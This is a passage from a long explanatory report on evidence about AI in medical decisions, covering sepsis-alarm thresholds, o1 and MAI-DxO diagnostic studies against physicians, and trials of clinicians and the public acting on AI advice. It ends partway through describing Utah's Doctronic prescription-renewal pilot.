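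The lower threshold finds about 1,300 more cases and produces about 23,300 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of early treatment, as in the formula for when to treat. It also depends on how staff react to the extra alarms. If staff responded to every alert at the higher threshold, but the extra alarms led them to ignore more than about 27% of alerts at the lower one, they would respond to fewer sepsis patients at the lower threshold.

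Michigan's hospital operations committee chose the original threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. For the second version, Epic suggested starting at 25. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A threshold of 25 would therefore catch fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A hospital that copies another's threshold may unknowingly miss many more or fewer cases than the other hospital does.

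The people who set the alarm's threshold make part of a life-and-death decision before the patients arrive. The threshold determines roughly how many people with sepsis will get no alert, and some of them will die because treatment started late. A doctor can reject a false alert, but nobody reviews the alerts that never appeared. Patients below the threshold depend on a nurse or doctor recognizing sepsis unaided. The Michigan doctors usually recognized it before the software did, and a hospital that cut back on bedside checks because it had an alarm would lose that protection.

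## Language models tested against physicians

A sepsis alarm estimates the risk of one condition, while a large language model can suggest a diagnosis for almost any complaint and can work from a patient's notes as doctors wrote them. In 2026 the journal *Science* published two studies in which language models outscored doctors, often by a wide margin. The researchers used published cases and hospital records, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

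### From a patient's record to a diagnosis

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. The software splits the patient's record into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a neural network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the network by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text, including medical writing. A network that reliably completes a sentence about fever and a new heart murmur with "endocarditis" (an infection of the heart's lining) has learned some medicine. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Before it answers, OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, also generates a long passage of reasoning in which it can list possible diseases and compare each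 with the findings.

Watson searched stored documents for candidate answers and scored each one, whereas a language model has no such list and its medical knowledge is spread across its weights. The model can therefore handle a long, untidy record without special preparation for each disease, but its mistakes are harder to trace. An answer may not come from any particular document, and the reasoning the model writes out may not show how it reached the answer. It also writes wrong diagnoses as fluently as right ones.

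### OpenAI's o1 on written cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1 with doctors in six experiments. The team was based mainly at Harvard's hospitals and at Stanford. Five of the experiments used written cases and an early version of the model, o1-preview.

The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes conferences where an expert works through a puzzling case. The developers of INTERNIST-I used the same series in 1982. On 143 recent cases, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. Counting any suggestion that might have helped raises the first figure to 97.9%. The model also chose the next test in 136 of the cases. Two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of them and unhelpful in two cases.

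Three other experiments reused cases that doctors and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had already attempted:

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, perfect scores (20 teaching cases in four stages) | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Senior 28 of 80; trainees 16 of 72 |
| Treatment and next steps, median score (5 cases) | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosis with reasons, median score (6 cases) | 97% | 92% | 74% |

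These gaps are weaker evidence than the emergency results, despite their size. The scores for doctors and GPT-4 came from earlier studies, so nobody graded all the answers together without knowing who wrote them. The written-reasoning scale rewards complete write-ups, which language models produce easily and busy doctors often skip. In the last row, the difference between o1-preview and the doctors fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

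The teaching cases also came with lists of diagnoses too dangerous to miss. From the first description of the patient, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than doctors or GPT-4 did. This is probably the most relevant of the written tests for life-and-death decisions. The study's abstract nevertheless reports that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) went further in the title of an earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the journal version sensibly dropped "superhuman".

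The remaining written experiment tested probability estimates, which doctors need to apply a treatment threshold. On five primary-care problems, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the chance of disease before and after a test result. Their estimates varied far more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview. The two models did about equally well overall, but o1-preview did much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians on one problem about the heart's blood supply.

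### Emergency patients at three points of care

For the sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave o1 and two senior internal-medicine doctors the text from each patient's record at three points: on arrival, when staff decide who needs care first (triage); after an emergency doctor's assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the doctors each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other senior doctors scored the lists without being told who had written them.

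| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. At admission it led by only two, and the team found significant differences only at the first two points of comparison. One plausible explanation is that the model is better at judging which diseases usually cause a given complaint, which matters less once test results arrive. An early lead could still be valuable, because the first suspected diagnosis often determines which tests a patient gets.

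The blinding mostly worked. When asked whether a list came from a person or a machine, one scorer answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. But the first scorer identified the source correctly in 15.2% of cases, so nearly all of that scorer's guesses were right. The two scorers also gave the same score only 54% of the time. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the model's lead at triage, though both are reasons not to treat the results from 76 patients as precise.

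Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that his main conclusion was that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). That fairly describes its ability to read records, but it is less clear that the model would be good at emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about who needs care first, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis.

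The doctors in the comparison were also not emergency physicians. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reports a test on emergency cases in which expert physicians got 92% right and three versions of ChatGPT got 97% to 99%. The study found no clear evidence that the models were better. The cases were probably too easy to reveal much of a difference, since the physicians and all three models scored above 90%.

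### MAI-DxO, a simulated panel of doctors

In the o1 study, people had already decided what to ask each patient and which tests to order. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to make those choices itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the system in a preprint a year before the *Science* paper.

The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest images and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. At each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

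A single language model plays five doctors. The first lists the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding. The second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would disprove it. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The five debate and then settle on the next step. They commit to a diagnosis only if their certainty is above a set threshold.

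Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient who became intoxicated while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. With the panel, the same model considered in the first round that he might have swallowed something toxic on the ward. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking some. A blood test for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, which supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

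The team picked this example because the two approaches disagreed, so it shows how the panel can help but not how often. The averages in the preprint are more informative:

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, no reference material | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
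| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the diagnostic ability evidently came from the underlying model. With no budget limit, the panel raised o3's accuracy by about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It clearly reduced the number of tests o3 ordered. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across different companies' models was 11 points.

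The version in *Science*, published on October 22, 2026, used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, and let doctors consult reference material. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors, and on 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for the doctors. The tests it chose cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as the doctors' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

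The preprint's figures of 85.5% against 20% still circulate, but they come from the earlier set-up and are not comparable with these. The Czech site Smartmania points out in *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* that the headline claim of "four times more accurate" holds only against doctors without reference material, who got 22% right in the new study. MAI-DxO was about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up.

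### Generalists facing specialist puzzles

The journal chooses its cases because they are hard and instructive. The 21 doctors in the preprint, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, spent an average of just under 12 minutes on each case. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, who would order the later tests. Nori and colleagues agree that expecting one doctor to master all these cases is unrealistic, and they ask whether the fair comparison would be with a whole hospital team.

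As with Watson for Oncology, whether a language model should make the decision depends on who would otherwise make it. In a remote clinic that is a generalist, and the results are encouraging for that setting. A teaching hospital already has specialists, and neither *Science* study tested a model against a team of them.

The size of the gap also depends on the test's rules. Access to reference material raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which closed nearly a quarter of the distance to MAI-DxO. A different set of cases can reverse the order. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 49.3% of the journal's cases right in Microsoft's preprint, compared with the doctors' 20%. In *AgentClinic*, a test in which the participant questions a simulated patient about cases drawn from medical exam questions, the same model got 34.2% and human physicians averaged 54%. This reversal may be chance,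 because only three physicians took part and their average is very uncertain (plus or minus 28.5 points). Still, a comparison with doctors applies only to the cases, doctors and rules in that test.

The difficulty of the journal's puzzles can't fully explain MAI-DxO's lead. The emergency cases include more ordinary illnesses, and the doctors did better on them, but MAI-DxO still led by 33 points.

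### Cases the model may have read

A model trained on a published case might recall the answer instead of working it out. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by splitting the journal cases at October 2023, when o1-preview's main training data ended. The model's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from memory. The model's accuracy on the later cases is more useful than the comparison.

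Other results also suggest that the models weren't relying on memory of the cases. Of the objections to these contests, this is the one with the strongest evidence against it. The six cases in the "diagnosis with reasons" experiment have never been public. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent journal cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO, and most of those appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older ones. The o1 study's emergency patients came from private hospital records, so memory is unlikely to explain the model's lead there.

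### A language model answering as the patient

In the preprint, MAI-DxO got its information about each case from another language model, called the Gatekeeper, rather than from a patient. The Gatekeeper was given the complete case file, including the final diagnosis, and released a finding only when MAI-DxO or the doctor requested it. If a requested test was missing from the file, the Gatekeeper generated a made-up but plausible result. The researchers had first tried the reply "not available", but it revealed which tests the patient's real doctors had ordered.

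The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it makes up could contain hints. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. This is good evidence against obvious leaks, though a subtle bias toward the right answer would be much harder to spot. The doctors being tested used the same Gatekeeper, so any hints were available to them too.

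A bigger difference from a clinic is that the Gatekeeper replied in clinical language. Real patients forget things, leave out what embarrasses them and describe symptoms in their own words. Turning "I came over funny" into a medical finding is a large part of a doctor's work, and that work was already done in the simulation. The simulated patient who drank hand sanitizer also admitted it as soon as he was asked, when a real patient might well have denied it.

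Google's researchers have focused more on conversation. According to Nori and colleagues, one study of Google's diagnostic model AMIE used fixed summaries of journal cases and asked for ten possible diagnoses, but a parallel study also assessed qualities such as empathy. Microsoft's team deliberately left out such qualities and measured only accuracy and cost.

A language model also marked the answers in the preprint. It counted a diagnosis as correct if any error in it would not change the patient's treatment much. Physicians marked 112 of the same answers and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. The marking therefore seems sound, as long as the reference diagnoses are right.

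That is less certain for the new emergency cases, which come from a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the database. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases prepared for the test and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). If the unreviewed cases contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them. MAI-DxO's 80.3% would then be either very close to the maximum or partly a result of matching incorrect reference diagnoses. The problem is smaller if the reviewers started with the most doubtful cases or if some of the corrections were minor.

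### Text without an examination, and answers without consequences

Both studies used text in place of a patient. A doctor in the room notices that someone is gray, sweating or too breathless to finish a sentence. In the o1 study, the model and the two comparison doctors had this information only if someone had written it down. That made the comparison fair, but it measured how well each reads a record. The later records probably also contained the treating doctors' suspicions, much as the first Epic sepsis score rose after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. This affects the triage results least, and o1 had its largest lead at triage.

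The scoring left out most of what makes a diagnosis risky. In the o1 study, a list of five diagnoses counted as a success if one was very close to the truth, whatever the other four were. A doctor who acted on one of the wrong diagnoses might order a dangerous procedure. Missing a torn artery counted the same as missing a mild infection, although it does far more harm. MAI-DxO had to commit to one answer, and its evaluation counted the dollar cost of tests but not their other drawbacks. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a usable system would also have to consider how invasive and risky a test is, how long the results take, and whether the hospital can do the test.

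None of the journal cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so the preprint could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases don't fill this gap. According to Libnanews, Microsoft's 325 patients had all been admitted to hospital and were selected only if they had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The 76 patients in the o1 study were evidently all admitted too, since each had a record at admission. Neither group included people with chest pain who could safely go home. A system that is good at finding rare diseases in sick people may also wrongly diagnose them in healthy people, which could lead to needless scans, biopsies and treatment.

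The emergency results suggest that, given the same written record of a patient ill enough to be admitted, a good language model is at least as likely as a senior generalist to name the disease, and more likely early on. The models in both studies are out of date, so current ones may well do better on the same tests. The results don't establish whether doctors make better decisions with such a model's help, or how much a more accurate system should decide alone.

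### The first tests with patients

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, starting with triage in emergency department waiting rooms, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will communicate with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent doctors. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI work, said in October 2026 that the study could begin within a couple of months, but there was no firm date.

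A study with real patients would include people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. The reference standard will matter a great deal. If the researchers only count how often the system agrees with the doctors, the study will have the same weakness as the concordance studies of Watson for Oncology. Following the patients to a confirmed diagnosis would be much better, and a randomised trial could show whether using the system improves patients' outcomes.

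Another limitation is that the o1 study's emergency patients, Microsoft's 325 emergency cases and the planned trial all come from the same Boston hospital. Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another, and a language model's performance may also depend on how thoroughly local staff write the notes it reads. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). That leaves little time to finish the Boston study and repeat it elsewhere before then.

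## What happens when doctors and patients act on AI advice

The usual safeguard against wrong answers from medical software is to have a person make the final decision. This protects patients only if that person rejects wrong advice and accepts right advice, which can't be measured by testing the software alone. Researchers have now tested how clinicians in Nairobi, doctors in Pakistan and members of the British public perform with AI advice, and the results are mostly disappointing.

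### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda first tried software with fixed decision trees, but it could not handle the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early language-model assistant. Its current tool, AI Consult, runs inside the software officers use to write their notes.

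When the officer moves on from a part of the record, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then shows a green signal if the model found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can read the comments and change the diagnosis or treatment, or carry on. One officer told Michigan Public that she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect "on any other day", and she credits the tool with helping her catch the defect.

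*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patient outcomes did not clearly differ between the two groups. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which sells the underlying model.

A randomised trial at 16 clinics followed, with funding from the Gates Foundation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They tracked 9,347 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis.

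Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and officers without it saw 24. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, but an effect that large now looks very unlikely. The trial provided little evidence about deaths, because only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital. Detecting a modest difference in those events would require more than 100,000 patients.

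Six family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) takes its headline from this result. But the notes are weaker evidence of better decisions than they seem, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The trial found no improvement in the treatment of fever, malaria, high blood pressure or malnutrition, although some of these groups were small.

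The reviewers considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. Because officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, they must have followed some or all of it in at least two-thirds of the 716 unjustified responses. Most of the advice was sound, so their usual mistake was probably following only part of it, which may help explain why the tool changed so little for patients.

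### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model's good advice when diagnosing difficult cases on paper. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which all the doctors had ordinary reference material and some could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

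The model is now old, but the pattern is not unique to it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In both studies, doctors often had the correct answer available but did not use it.

One response is to train doctors to use the software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. All the doctors had been trained in AI and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions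 for three of the cases.

The doctors with error-free suggestions scored an average of 84.9%, and those whose suggestions contained errors scored 73.3%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The gap in the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was larger, at 18.3 percentage points. The newsletter gives the gap in the main score as 14 points, although the averages differ by 11.6. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment.

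AI-Rx also attributes the fall to "AI exposure", but both groups had the AI. The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but it can't show whether they would have done better with none. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. This is a large effect, though it suggests that the doctors often resisted the wrong advice. The trial included errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would expect from a good system. Doctors who rarely see errors may check less carefully, so each error could have a larger effect in a hospital.

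A later randomised trial tested a way to reduce the bias. The 72 doctors, all with AI training, received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three different language models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

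### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Doctors who lose the skill to work without AI software can't check its results either. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

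The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

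However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening program at the same time, on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

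The results with the software switched on strengthen this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so a fall even with its help suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because regular use of AI may have made the doctors in them worse than normal when they worked without it.

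Both explanations fit the figures. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

Even if the software was responsible, doctors with an average of 27 years' experience probably did not forget in three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may have paid less attention, which would be easier to reverse. The consequences for patients are also unclear, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for a long period, then tested them all without it, would settle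 much of this.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many patients consult a chatbot before they see a clinician. In a 2026 poll reported in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who had, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician. If someone who is seriously ill feels reassured by a chatbot's answer, they may not see a doctor who could correct it.

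Bean and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, tested how well people use AI medical advice. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

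The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario directly, but much of that performance disappeared in conversation:

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a language model as for those with one. Using a model made less difference to participants' choice of what to do. Those with a model chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as those without one, while the models alone chose correctly in 56.3%.

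The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

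The study used models from 2024 and people who were not ill. A frightened patient might describe the symptoms more fully, or less clearly. A newer model might ask better questions, but we could not tell that from a higher score on medical exams. When the team replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition, far more than the real people did. The simulated and real results did not match on particular scenarios either. Microsoft also used a language model in place of the patient, which is a reason to be cautious about MAI-DxO's results.

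### Chatbots and emergencies

For a patient at home, an exact diagnosis usually matters less than knowing whether to go to hospital now. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The figure was widely repeated, but it is based on only two illnesses.

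The team wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. Only four descriptions were unambiguous emergencies, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 64 responses to these four, 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In a further test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service missed none of 128 emergencies.

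The result also depends on how the chatbot has to answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues made it choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same cases to six other models. With the original format, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the case was presented as a message a patient might write, they underrated 50% if they answered in their own words and 21% if they had to choose a letter.

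Every answer in the 50% told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is much safer than waiting two days. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not check its error rate. In the original data, ChatGPT Health underrated the basic version of one of the four emergencies. Neither 25% nor 51.6% is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

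Another finding in the original study does not depend on the four-letter scale. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who may be suicidal. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. This is a serious fault, because normal results do not make such a patient safer.

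Tests of other chatbots give mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, which mostly recognized the emergencies. But half of its cases were emergencies, so a program that sent every patient to hospital would have caught all of them and still scored only 50%.

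All these tests used written descriptions, most of them far more orderly than the messages real patients send. As *CARE-Bench* points out, a single-message test also can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice when the patient mentions a new symptom. The Oxford trial suggests that much of the risk arises in this kind of exchange.

### When a human check catches errors

A check can do harm as well as good. Suppose the software is right in a share *a* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but replaces a share *w* of its right answers with wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is

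a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than the software's own accuracy only when (1 − a)c > aw. If the software is right 90% of the time and the clinician corrects half of its errors, she adds 5 percentage points. She loses that gain if she overrules more than about one in 18 of its right answers. If the software is right 98% of the time and she still corrects half of its errors, the limit is about one in 98. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a check that reliably caught the fatal ones could be worthwhile even if it lowered average accuracy.

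Clinicians will probably do better if they form their own opinion before they see the software's. AI Consult comments only after the officer has written something, and radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial were instructed to look at the images before revealing the marked areas. The evidence that this order helps is indirect. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected help from AI, which suggests that expecting help makes doctors search less carefully. But doctors who look first still know that help is coming. None of the trials described here randomly varied whether doctors saw the advice before or after making their own judgement.

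Time is an equally plausible condition, and these trials did not test it either. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial of automation bias, lists long shifts and reduced vigilance among the suspected causes, but the planned comparison does not isolate their effects. In Nairobi, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, so officers had little extra time to consider its comments. This may be one reason they often adopted only part of the advice.

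Telling doctors where the system fails has the best experimental support. In the trial with 72 doctors, traffic-light ratings combined with information about the model's overall accuracy raised scores, though it is unclear how much each contributed. General training in AI is evidently not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had received it and wrong advice still lowered their scores. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the damage.

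The warning also has to come from a source other than the model's own confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underrated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their rated answers, so the ratings would tell a doctor almost nothing about which answers to doubt. Ratings from other models are more informative, but they will fail when all the models make the same mistake.

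Finally, the person must be able to overrule the software. The Swedish radiologists used that power well when they dismissed hundreds of false alarms. But it is not enough, because the doctors in Pakistan could also reject any suggestion. The Oxford participants could choose freely among the conditions their chatbot mentioned, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

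## Prescriptions renewed without a doctor in Utah

In the Nairobi and Pakistan trials, a clinician could reject anything the software suggested. Utah is testing a service that is meant to remove that check in stages. Doctronic, a New York company, runs a chatbot that decides whether to renew a prescription a clinician has already written. Doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). When the state announced the project in January 2026, many news reports described it as prescribing without a doctor.

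### How the state waived its own rules

American states allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, and software has no license. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time to see whether the rule needs changing, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. A first agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can grant two one-year extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

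Doctronic, the office and the state's licensing division signed their agreement in October 2025, though its published title is still *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement allows the software to authorize renewals, and the division promises not to treat this as practicing without a license. The division also promises not to discipline a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber for a renewal, relying on the software and never dealing with the patient. The office's FAQ nevertheless describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

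The agreement does not waive federal law or a patient's right to sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Its terms of service, however, stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. State officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the FAQ now states that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Insurance helps pay successful claims but does not settle who was at fault.

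### A renewal from start to finish

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of blood-pressure pills. She opens a free account, and the service tells her she is dealing with AI. It verifies her identity and checks that she is physically in Utah, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Under the signed plan, she then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and looks her up in Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

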